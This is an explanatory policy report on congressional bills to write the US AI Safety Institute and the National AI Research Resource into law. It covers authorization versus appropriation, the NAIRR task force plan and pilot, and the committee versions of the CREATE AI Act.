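# Bills to Write the US AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource into Law

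## How Congress creates a research body and how it pays for one

The US AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource are federal AI bodies that began without a law of their own. Since 2023, members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills to write them into statute. The main bills are the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the AI Security and Innovation Act. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

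The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began under President Biden as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It evaluates advanced AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared federal pool of computing power, data, software and training for researchers and students, many of whom could not otherwise afford these. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, has run it as a pilot since January 2024.

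### Two laws and two sets of committees

An authorization is a provision of law that gives the government authority to act. It can create an agency or program, set its duties and state how much Congress may later give it, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law, normally annual, that lets an agency spend. The Constitution requires only the appropriation, while House and Senate rules call for an authorization first. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, traces the House rule of 1837 to complaints that fights over new policy were delaying spending bills. The Senate adopted a similar rule in 1850.

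Different committees authorize a research body and fund it. For AISI and NAIRR, the authorizing committees are the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The House and Senate appropriations committees fund NIST and NSF in the same annual bill, so a proposal with unanimous support in the House Science Committee can still receive no money.

Congress can fund a program that no law has authorized, even though its rules generally require authorization first. If a House spending bill funds something unauthorized, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that the provision breaks the rules. If the chair agrees, the provision is removed. But the House can waive the rule before debate starts, and the Senate's rule mainly restricts amendments that individual senators offer on the floor. Once an appropriation has become law, the missing authorization hardly matters. Saturno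 quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, as saying that such an appropriation "carries its own authorization".

Congress often funds programs whose funding authorizations have lapsed. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorizations that had lapsed before fiscal 2026 began, and links 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for that year. This is limited evidence that a body with no statute is safe, because the law that created a program can remain in force after its funding authorization lapses.

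Appropriations are also often late. Congress then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually near the previous year's level. Congress had passed none of the 12 regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the House cleared a stopgap on September 1, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The stopgap, which runs out on December 11, 2026, held NASA at its 2026 level of $24.4 billion, although the White House had asked for $18.8 billion. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a Senate appropriator who expected another stopgap lasting into February or March.

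A stopgap spending bill can protect an existing office from proposed cuts by continuing its funding at the previous year's level. A new office has no previous level to continue, so it has to wait for a full-year bill, find room in its parent agency's budget, or get Congress to write an exception (an "anomaly") into the stopgap.

### What a dollar figure does

An authorizing bill can name a sum, authorize "such sums as may be necessary", or not mention money, but none of these options gives an agency any funding.

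A sum stated in an authorization acts as a ceiling under House and Senate rules, and tells appropriators what the authorizing committee thinks the work will cost. Appropriators can provide less, or nothing, even if the authorization specifies "not less than" some amount. For example, the 2026 bill to codify CAISI would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, while Congress had appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. If passed as written, the bill would allow appropriators to double the center's budget under the rules, but would not require them to.

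An authorization of "such sums as may be necessary" sets no ceiling and leaves the amount to the appropriators. A bill with no figure has nearly the same legal effect, because GAO treats a law that gives an agency duties costing money as sufficient authority to fund them. Such laws were normally written without a figure for most of the nineteenth century. According to Saturno, the phrase "authorized to be appropriated" came into use only in the 1920s.

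The 2025 version of the CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law, does not specify how much money the resource would get. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers, attributed this to the tight federal budget and warned that NSF would have to run the resource out of its existing budget if Congress provided no new money. An agency cannot simply move money into an activity from an account that Congress set aside for other purposes. It has more discretion within a broad research account, but spending on computing time there leaves less for other research.

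House politics also favors leaving out the dollar amount. The House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, the Republican leadership's guidelines for scheduling bills in 2025 and 2026, rule out "such sums" language. They also call for bills that authorize money for a new program to cut other authorizations by the same amount. A provision needs no offset if it names no amount and the agency can reasonably do the work from its regular administrative budget. It is debatable whether a national computing resource meets that test, but a sponsor with no offset to propose has a reason to seek the exemption.

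The same protocols require a sunset clause, which ends a law or program on a set date. That date can be no more than seven years after the first year of funding. For discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, the sunset may apply only to the funding authorization, so a bill can meet the requirement and still leave the body in law indefinitely.

### From introduction to signature

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject, and many bills get no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair picks the ones that get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The key step is the markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. They may replace the entire text with a new one, known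 as a substitute. If a majority then votes to "report" the bill, the full chamber can consider it. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they expect to lose, so a lopsided committee vote is weaker evidence of a bill's prospects than it may seem.

In the House, majority-party leaders decide what reaches the floor. Most bills that get there do so under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. It suits a small bill with support in both parties, but Republican conference rules limit its use. Unless a majority of the elected leadership grants a waiver, the leader may not schedule a bill this way if it creates a program without eliminating or reducing one of equal or greater size, or if its estimated cost exceeds $100 million without an equal cut elsewhere. The CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year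 for six years, or $120 million in total, which could exceed the $100 million limit, depending on how many years the estimate covers. The Democrats who take over the House in January 2027 need not keep these rules.

Most measures reach the Senate floor by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks the chamber to take up a bill, and one objection defeats the request (Congressional Research Service, *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor*, 2017). Senators usually tell their party leader about an objection beforehand, through a notice called a hold.

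The leader can ignore a hold and move to take up the bill, but opponents can then debate that motion at length, and ending debate on legislation usually takes 60 votes and several days. They can do the same on the bill itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate*, leaders therefore tend to set a contested measure aside unless it matters a great deal to them and to a supermajority of the chamber. Few research bills matter that much. Since 2011 Senate rules have called on senators to publish written holds within two days of session, but it is unclear whether this covers holds placed by phone or in conversation, so a bill can stall without any public record of who stopped it.

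If both chambers pass the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Floor time is scarce, so sponsors of small bills often try to attach them to a larger one that Congress is sure to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Congress enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and did so again for 2026. That record is part of the reason members attach measures that have little to do with defense. A senator who would block a research bill on its own may not want to delay the defense bill over it.

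Attaching a smaller bill to the NDAA has drawbacks. The committee responsible for the smaller bill has to agree, and negotiators can drop the text when they reconcile the House and Senate versions. The NDAA is also an authorization, so a research body written into law this way would still need an appropriation.

A bill can also pass as part of a wider year-end package. The CRA said in its notice that the CREATE AI Act would need to be part of one to advance. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on December 3, 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining another stopgap funding bill, the NDAA and other measures in one bill.

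Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end expires (Library of Congress, 2020). Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but committee votes do not carry over. The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, ends on January 3, 2027.

### What a body rests on without a statute

Until a bill becomes law, the body it would codify needs another legal basis. One possibility is an executive order, in which the president directs an agency to set up an office or carry out a task. A later president can revoke the order with a signature. Under House precedents, an executive order also does not by itself authorize an appropriation unless its authority comes from a statute.

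Agencies can also create offices under their general powers. Congress has given NIST and NSF broad duties in law, and their leaders can organize staff to carry them out. Such a broad grant is often enough to satisfy the House rule on authorization, so an office without its own statute may still be legally sound. But the officials who set it up, or their successors, can rename it, give it other work or close it without a vote in Congress, subject to any conditions Congress has put on the agency's money. AISI was renamed this way in 2025.

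Appropriations committees also publish reports explaining their bills, in which they often tell an agency to spend a certain amount on a certain activity. These instructions are not law, but the Congressional Research Service observes that officials generally treat similar language in defense reports as a mandate. An agency has good reason to comply because it will need the same committee's goodwill next year, though the committee can leave the instruction out of that year's report.

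A statute is harder to undo than an executive action because repealing it takes another law, but it does not require Congress to keep funding the body it creates. Existing and proposed federal bodies can have both a statute and funding, only one of them, or neither.

| Own statute? | Money? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | NASA, which Congress created by a 1958 act and funds every year |
| Yes | No | The Office of Technology Assessment since its closure |
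| No | Yes | GAO's science and technology office, which dates from 2019 |
| No | No | A proposed office for a science adviser to Congress |

A 1972 act created the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress its own analysis of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies and other papers before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress never repealed the act. GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office took over some of the same work. GAO set it up at Congress's direction, apparently without a separate founding act, and planned to expand its staff from 49 analysts to 140. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended the science adviser's office after studying Congress's need for technical advice.

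In the negotiations over fiscal 2020 spending, the House had backed $6 million to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the final agreement gave OTA nothing, did not create the adviser's office, and added $40 million to GAO's budget, partly for more science and technology staff. Congress thus funded hiring for a GAO office that apparently had no statute of its own, but did not fund OTA, which had one.

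## 2020 to early 2024: two bodies begin without permanent laws

The proposal for a national AI research resource reached Congress on June 4, 2020, when members of both parties introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, sponsored it in the House with one Republican and one other Democrat. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Senate version with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The title suggests that the sponsors wanted the resource studied before they asked Congress to build it.

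Congress included the task force proposal in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a broad law on federal AI research. That act became Division E of the NDAA for fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI research, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. As part of the defense bill, the task force proposal became law seven months after it was introduced.

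### What the 2020 act created

Section 5106 of the act defines NAIRR but does not create it. Congress required NSF to set up a 12-member task force to study whether such a resource was feasible and advisable, and to write a plan for building and sustaining it. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) reserves four seats each for federal agencies, universities and private organizations, and ends the task force 90 days after its final report.

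The same act required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence and authorized $10 million for it for fiscal 2021. It also required NSF to start a program of AI research institutes if appropriators provided the money. Lawmakers were evidently willing to create AI bodies by statute in 2020, but they wanted a plan for NAIRR first.

Another provision gave NSF some legal ground to offer computing anyway. It requires NSF to "ensure adequate access to research and education infrastructure" for AI, which may include developing new computing resources and working with cloud computing companies. The wording is broad enough to cover much of what the NAIRR pilot later did, but it does not mention NAIRR or require NSF to run a shared national system.

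### The task force's plan

NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the task force in June 2021. It held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. A majority of its members voted to approve the final report, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). The report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), came out on January 24, 2023.

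The task force described an "access divide" in AI research, much of which depended on computing power and data that few researchers outside large companies, wealthy universities and national laboratories could get. It cited estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) cost about $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The task force argued that the divide drew talent out of universities into a few rich companies and narrowed the range of people and ideas in the field.

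The task force's evidence on costs is stronger than its evidence on harm. As a sign that innovation was suffering, it noted that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. Many things other than researchers' lack of computing could explain that.

#### Who would run it

The task force considered giving the whole resource to one agency. This would have made responsibility clear, but members worried that the agency would serve its own mission and neglect researchers funded by other agencies. They instead borrowed the government's existing model for large shared instruments such as synchrotrons, in which one agency looks after the core facility and others pay for parts of it.

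A majority of the task force chose NSF as the home agency. NSF would house a program office of 8 to 10 federal staff and pay an outside organization, the "operating entity", to run NAIRR from day to day. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set NAIRR's direction and choose what resources to include. The operating entity would run a common web portal, train users and allocate computing time, but most of the computers would belong to universities, federally funded laboratories and companies. Four advisory groups would cover science, technology, ethics and users' needs, and an independent evaluator would check the results.

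This design also divided the funding. The task force wanted Congress to give NSF the money for the operating entity, and to give each contributing agency the money for the machines and data it would pay for. Some likely contributors, such as the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, get their money from different annual spending bills than NSF does. Full funding would therefore have required several appropriations subcommittees to agree every year to support the same project.

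#### What it would cost and what the money would buy

The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years, in 2022 dollars.

| Year | Computing, data and other resources | Operating entity | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| 2 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| 3 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
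| 4 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| 5 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| 6 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six years | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | about $2.6 billion |

About 85% of the money would go to the resources themselves. Agencies would commit $750 million every two years to a new group of at least six providers, each serving NAIRR for up to six years. With three groups running at once, a third of the equipment could be replaced every two years. An award could be at most $200 million, with about $90 million to buy equipment and $110 million to run it. The operating entity's $60 million a year would include $15 million for training and user support and $10 million for the portal and connecting the providers' systems.

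The task force measured computing in hours on a "quad-GPU node", a server with four of the graphics processors that do most AI computation. NAIRR would start with 48 to 60 million node-hours, enough to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. It could instead give 25,000 people that many hours and let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem the size of training GPT-3. By these figures, each of those projects would use as much computing as 625 ordinary users. At full capacity, NAIRR would be about three times as large and serve up to 150,000 users.

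The $2.25 billion budget may not be enough to serve 150,000 people. The task force based its estimate partly on one agency's spending on advanced computing from fiscal 2016 to 2021. After adjusting for unmet demand, it calculated that about 19,000 users had needed just over $1 billion, or $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, the budget would cover about 42,000 people. Serving 150,000 would require much cheaper computing or much lighter use per person.

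The plan also aimed well below the largest commercial models. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Later in 2023, President Biden set the threshold for companies to report on their most powerful models at 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many. NAIRR as designed would have let academics study large models and train moderately large ones, but they could not have used it to match a leading company's biggest training run.

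#### A pilot to bridge the gap

Under the plan, Congress would first authorize NAIRR and appropriate money for it. The task force attached a draft bill that would have required NSF to establish the resource within a year and authorized $440 million annually for fiscal 2023 through 2028. Researchers were to have a basic service within 21 months of the program's start. The CREATE AI Act, introduced later in 2023, was meant to turn the plan into law.

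Because that was a long wait, the task force suggested a pilot. NSF and its partners could open existing computers, data sets and software to AI researchers almost at once, with some extra money to cover the added use. The pilot would run while NAIRR was being built and wind down once NAIRR was fully operating, in its second year.

The 2020 act required the task force to close 90 days after submitting its report, which meant late April 2023. By then Congress had not enacted the draft bill or any other law to create NAIRR. For the next nine months, NAIRR existed only as a definition in the U.S. Code and a plan.

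### Executive Order 14110 and the NAIRR pilot

President Biden revived the pilot on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110, which gave AI tasks to agencies across the government. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". Agencies that NSF chose as partners had 45 days to report what computing, data and software they could contribute. NSF also had to identify suitable resources from private companies.

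The order provided no money. A clause near the end makes it "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is standard in executive orders and reflects the limits on a president's power over spending. Biden could require NSF to start a pilot, but NSF had to assemble it from existing budgets, other agencies' computers and donations.

NSF launched the pilot on January 24, 2024, four days before the deadline and exactly a year after the task force's report. Ten other federal agencies took part, including the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, along with 25 companies and nonprofits. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and support, and Microsoft $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers access to their models. By comparison, the task force had budgeted $375 million a year for resources, though the pilot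 could also draw on supercomputers the government had already paid for.

NSF divided the pilot into four parts. One gave researchers access to computing and data for open research. Another, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, handled work on sensitive data. The other two covered shared software and classroom teaching. In May 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects to receive computing time. The machines included Frontera at the University of Texas, Delta at the University of Illinois and Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

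Thirty-five projects is a small number compared with the 50,000 users in the plan. But the pilot showed that NSF could assemble a shared service quickly without a new law, since the 2020 act already let it provide AI computing. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) says the pilot was planned to run for two years. The task force had intended it as a stopgap until the permanent resource opened, but in January 2024 no one was building that resource.

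### A safety institute inside NIST

AISI is less directly connected to the order, which does not mention it. The order gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and the department created AISI at NIST to do much of the work. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

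The main tasks were due within 270 days, by late July 2024. NIST had to write a companion to its existing AI risk guidance for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The guidelines were mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general models that could pose serious security risks. The order also assigned the Commerce Department work on labeling AI-generated content and on international standards. When the department announced AISI, it said the institute's first jobs would include work on safety and testing standards, the authentication of AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers.

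In February 2024 the department named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, as AISI's first director. Elham Tabassi, a NIST official who had sat on the NAIRR task force, became chief technology officer. That April the institute added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety.

Also in February, the department announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, nonprofits and other organizations to help AISI develop its guidelines and measurement methods. Members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The consortium gave AISI, a small office, access to outside expertise, but many members had a commercial interest in the content of the guidelines.

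#### The powers NIST already had

NIST did not need a new law to do this work because the 2020 act had added a section on AI to the agency's 1901 statute. The section (15 U.S.C. 278h–1) requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to support standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias. It also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST must update periodically. NIST published the first version in January 2023.

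The section then lists things NIST's director may do, including research on safety, security and resistance to attack. Most of AISI's early work fits within the section.

| AISI's early work | NIST's existing power |
|---|---|
| Risk guidance for generative AI | Develop and update the voluntary risk framework |
| Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities | Support research on auditing methods and benchmarks |
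| Red-teaming guidelines | Support best practices for safety, security and robustness |
| Test environments | Establish testbeds |
| The consortium | Enter cooperative research agreements |

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law on semiconductors and research, gave NIST the power to establish testbeds. It also directs the agency, in the U.S. Code section *Artificial intelligence*, to continue its AI work, partly by expanding its scientific staff and research infrastructure.

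Congress had also authorized money for NIST's AI section, starting at $64 million for fiscal 2021 and rising by about 10% a year to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025. The total of about $391 million was for all of NIST's work under the section. None of it was set aside for AISI, which did not exist when Congress chose the figures.

These powers do not let NIST force companies to cooperate. The standards and the risk framework are voluntary, and NIST cannot use the section to demand access to a model or delay its release. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department, but it did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. AISI had to persuade companies to let it test their models.

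### What a statute could supply

Existing law allowed NSF to run the pilot and NIST to run AISI, so a new statute would mainly make the two bodies harder to end. The executive order gave them no lasting protection, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

For NAIRR, a statute could also supply the parts of the plan that the pilot lacked. The task force's draft bill would have made the resource a duty of NSF, set up the operating entity and steering committee, and expressly authorized agencies on the committee to give the operating entity resources or money. It also set out who could use NAIRR and required a free tier of access and public information about every project. Under the pilot, those choices rested largely with NSF and its partners, and companies decided how much to donate and for how long. The authorized $440 million a year would have given appropriators a target.

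AISI stood to gain fewer legal powers from a statute because NIST's were already broad. But a statute could give the institute a name, a director and a list of duties that officials could not change on their own, and could turn some of NIST's options into obligations. If the Commerce Department had closed AISI in early 2024, the 2020 act would still have required NIST to maintain its risk framework and take part in setting standards. But under the act, NIST's director "may" support research on auditing and benchmarks, and nothing in the relevant section specifically requires NIST to test companies' models, so NIST could have stopped evaluating advanced AI systems and still met its duties.

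## 2023 to 2024: the CREATE AI Act and its plan for public compute

Six months after the NAIRR task force published its plan, members of both chambers introduced a bill to carry it out, the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act. Senators Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Cory Booker (D-NJ), Todd Young (R-IN) and Mike Rounds (R-SD) introduced the Senate version, S. 2714, on July 27, 2023. Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the 2020 task force bill, introduced the House version, H.R. 5077, a day later with partners including Michael McCaul (R-TX). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), lists 57 Democrats and 12 Republicans as House sponsors.

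### Why the sponsors wanted it

The sponsors adopted the task force's argument about the access divide. A fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, describes access to NAIRR as free or low-cost. It puts NSF's funding for AI research in fiscal 2023 at $700 million, much less than companies were spending.

The House Science Committee took up the bill in September 2024, and *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) provides a transcript. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train and that the next generation of leading models would cost more than $1 billion each. He feared that universities would lose their place in the field, and he valued their research because they publish openly and other institutions check their results. Zoe Lofgren of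 California, the committee's senior Democrat, added that researchers outside the big companies needed computing power to develop safeguards against harm.

Obernolte was too optimistic when he told the committee that the bill "will fix that problem". No version of the bill would have authorized more than $430 million a year for the whole resource, less than half of his estimate for training a single future model. Still, a lot of useful research involves testing existing models or training small ones, and NAIRR could have paid for much of it.

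### Who would run it

The bill closely followed the task force's design. AGORA's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), an archived copy of the text as introduced, divides control among a steering subcommittee, an NSF office, an outside operator and advisory committees.

The steering subcommittee would consist of federal agencies and be part of the interagency committee that already coordinates AI research under the 2020 act. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair it and choose its members. It would approve NAIRR's operating plan, request its budget, define performance measures and check the results at least once a year. The bill would also authorize the member agencies to give the operator computers, data or money.

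The bill required NSF to set up a program management office, with at least three full-time employees, to oversee daily work. The task force had recommended 8 to 10. The office would choose the operator through a competition, supervise its contract and coordinate other agencies' contributions.

The operator, or operating entity, had to be a nongovernmental organization or a consortium. A consortium could include federally funded research and development centers, which are laboratories that outside organizations run for the government. The operator would do much the same work as in the task force's plan. NSF's office would review the operator every year and replace it if its work was unsatisfactory.

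The advisory committees would have included members from government, companies, universities and public interest groups. The bill exempted these committees from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. Companies that hoped to supply the resource could therefore have advised on it without the public seeing their advice.

The bill assigned many important decisions to the head of the NSF office "acting through the Director of the Operating Entity". In practice, the operator would have written the fee schedule and the rules for reviewing applications, while a federal official would have been responsible for them. An office with three employees might have struggled to check that work.

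### What it would offer, and to whom

NAIRR had to provide at least four kinds of resource.

- **Computing.** This meant a mix of NAIRR's own or partners' machines and commercial cloud services, with an open-source software environment. Researchers would also get an application programming interface, a connection through which their programs could send requests to AI models.
- **Data.** The operator would select data repositories by competitive bidding, give access to existing curated datasets and create a commons where researchers could share data, code and models. It would also explore ways to open federal statistics to users.
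- **Education.** Users would get training materials and technical support, and NAIRR would run outreach for groups underrepresented in science and engineering.
- **Testbeds.** These are facilities in which researchers can measure and compare AI systems. NAIRR would arrange access to them with NIST and publish a catalog of open ones.

Researchers, teachers and students could apply if they worked or studied at a university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center in the United States. Small businesses qualified only if they had already received federal funding, such as a small-business research grant. This excluded large companies and startups that relied entirely on private investors. The directors of NSF and the White House science office could add categories.

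The bill denied NAIRR access to anyone who worked for, or had authority to act for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It did not exclude people for their citizenship alone, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university could still have used NAIRR, provided the student was not working for the Chinese government.

The operator could charge fees, but any fee schedule had to include a free tier. Users who needed more could pay a price based on cost. The bill tied the size of the free tier to "appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand", so it did not guarantee any particular amount of free computing.

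### Computing time for safety research

The bill would have required a process for reviewing every application and another for auditing the research itself, covering privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security and trustworthiness. It also called for guidance on scientific integrity, with a confidential way for researchers, staff or members of the public to report violations.

A further clause gave research on these subjects an advantage. The operator had to:

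1. consider how far a project related to privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security, risk reduction or trustworthiness when deciding who got computing time;
2. give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects focused mainly on such topics;
3. consider those projects "on a priority basis" in its rankings when researchers asked for more computing than NAIRR had.

Suppose a professor at a state university wants to know whether an AI model's safety training survives retraining on new data. She asks for 20,000 hours on a NAIRR server. The operator has 100,000 hours to give out that quarter and has received requests for 150,000, of which 60,000 are for safety, privacy and similar projects. It has decided that "a significant percentage" means 30%.

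The professor qualifies through her university, and her project passes the ethics and security review. Because its main focus is safety, it can draw on the 30,000 hours set aside for safety projects. If other safety projects use up those hours, she still has priority for the remaining 70,000 over applicants such as a chemist who wants to train a model to predict the properties of new materials. But if the free tier covers only 5,000 hours per project, she may have to pay for the other 15,000.

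The 30% in this example is invented because the bill did not define "significant". An operator could have chosen 10% or 50%. The list of favored topics ended with any others "that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". The chemist could argue that better batteries are in the public interest and ask for the same priority. If the operator interpreted those words generously, safety researchers would have had little advantage over anyone else. The clause also applied only to computing, so it gave the professor no special claim to data or technical support.

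### Supporters and critics

Large technology companies backed the bill. The House Science Committee's page for the House version, *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023), lists endorsements from OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, also endorsed it. A press release from Senator Cory Booker's office included supportive statements from Microsoft and from NSF, which hoped to work with Congress "to see the NAIRR realized". Universities stood to gain the most, since their researchers and students would have been the main users.

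Google, Microsoft and IBM also sell cloud computing, and the bill required NAIRR to include public cloud providers. A program meant to reduce a few companies' dominance of AI research could therefore end up paying those same companies. Researchers who studied commercial models through NAIRR would also depend on the developers to keep offering access. But the bill required other kinds of computing too, and renting cloud services is a quick way to start before new machines are ready. Because the bill set no limit on the commercial share, NAIRR's reliance on commercial providers would have been determined by NSF, the operator, and how much Congress gave them to spend on alternatives.

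In *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, urged Congress to examine overlapping responsibilities for funding and oversight, and possible requirements on diversity and inclusion. Responsibilities did overlap in the bill, which had both the steering subcommittee and the NSF office solicit bids for the operating entity, help choose the winner, and help develop funding opportunities for resources. A dispute between the White House and NSF could have delayed the whole project. The diversity provisions named wider access as a goal and required outreach, but they reserved no computing time for particular groups.

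Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the broader push for AI legislation. In his opening statement at the July 2024 markup, which the committee released as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working to give federal agencies power over AI. He warned that such regulation would hurt entrepreneurs and put the country behind China. That complaint does not fit the CREATE AI Act very well. The bill set rules for people who chose to use a public resource and placed no duties on companies that built AI with their own money. A skeptic of federal spending had better grounds to object, because the introduced bill committed NSF to a large program without indicating its cost.

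### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a planned markup in May 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), but approved it on July 31 by 19 votes to 7. The record of that meeting, Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), shows that members passed every other bill on the agenda by voice vote. Democrats and their allies held 14 of the committee's seats, so at least five Republicans must have voted yes. Axios (2024) reported that several amendments from Cruz failed at the meeting, including one to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI.

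The committee adopted a substitute from Young, which appears in full in U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024), the version the committee formally reported that December. The substitute removed the steering subcommittee and moved its main powers to the NSF office, which would approve the operating plan and develop the budget after consulting other agencies. This dealt with the overlap the American Action Forum had criticized. The substitute also removed the clause that expressly let other agencies give the operator money, so they would have had to find authority for such payments in other laws. NAIRR still needed those agencies' computers and data, but the agencies would have had less say in how it ran.

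The substitute also deleted the clause on computing time for safety research. Applicants would still have gone through reviews and audits covering safety and ethics, but the professor in the example would have had no reserved hours and no priority over the chemist, though the operator could have chosen to favor her project. The substitute also removed the guidance on scientific integrity, the confidential reporting system, and the minimum of three staff. It made advisory committees optional and ended their exemption from the law on open meetings.

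Some additions would make NAIRR easier for outsiders to judge. The NSF office would send Congress a public annual report listing the projects that had used the resource, and the operator would encourage users to release their software as open source. Another addition would extend eligibility for federal staff from executive agencies to Congress and the courts.

### The House committee's version

The House Science Committee approved its version, along with eight other bills, on September 11, 2024, by a voice vote that left no record of how each member voted. Lofgren said at the start of the meeting that members had already agreed on every bill and amendment. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, presented the CREATE AI Act as a way to ensure that research under the NAIRR pilot could continue. He stressed that none of the nine bills imposed regulations.

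Lofgren offered the substitute, and the committee adopted it with a few technical corrections requested by the White House science office. Her text, House Science Committee Democrats' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), kept the steering subcommittee but removed its power to approve the operating plan, leaving it to review the plan and make recommendations. The White House science director would share the chair with NSF's director and a representative of another member agency, who would change every year. The subcommittee would also have to prevent needless duplication of an existing program that coordinates federal research on networking and computing.

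The two committees thus agreed on a larger role for NSF, and differed on how much formal say to leave other agencies.

| | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Senate committee's version | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must create NAIRR | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | If NSF's director judges the pilot successful and money is available |
| Steering subcommittee | Yes, with the White House science director as chair | None | Yes, with three co-chairs |
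| Daily oversight | NSF office with at least three staff | NSF office with no minimum staff | NSF's director |
| Advisory bodies | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Authorized funding | No figure | No figure | $430 million a year, fiscal 2025–2030 |

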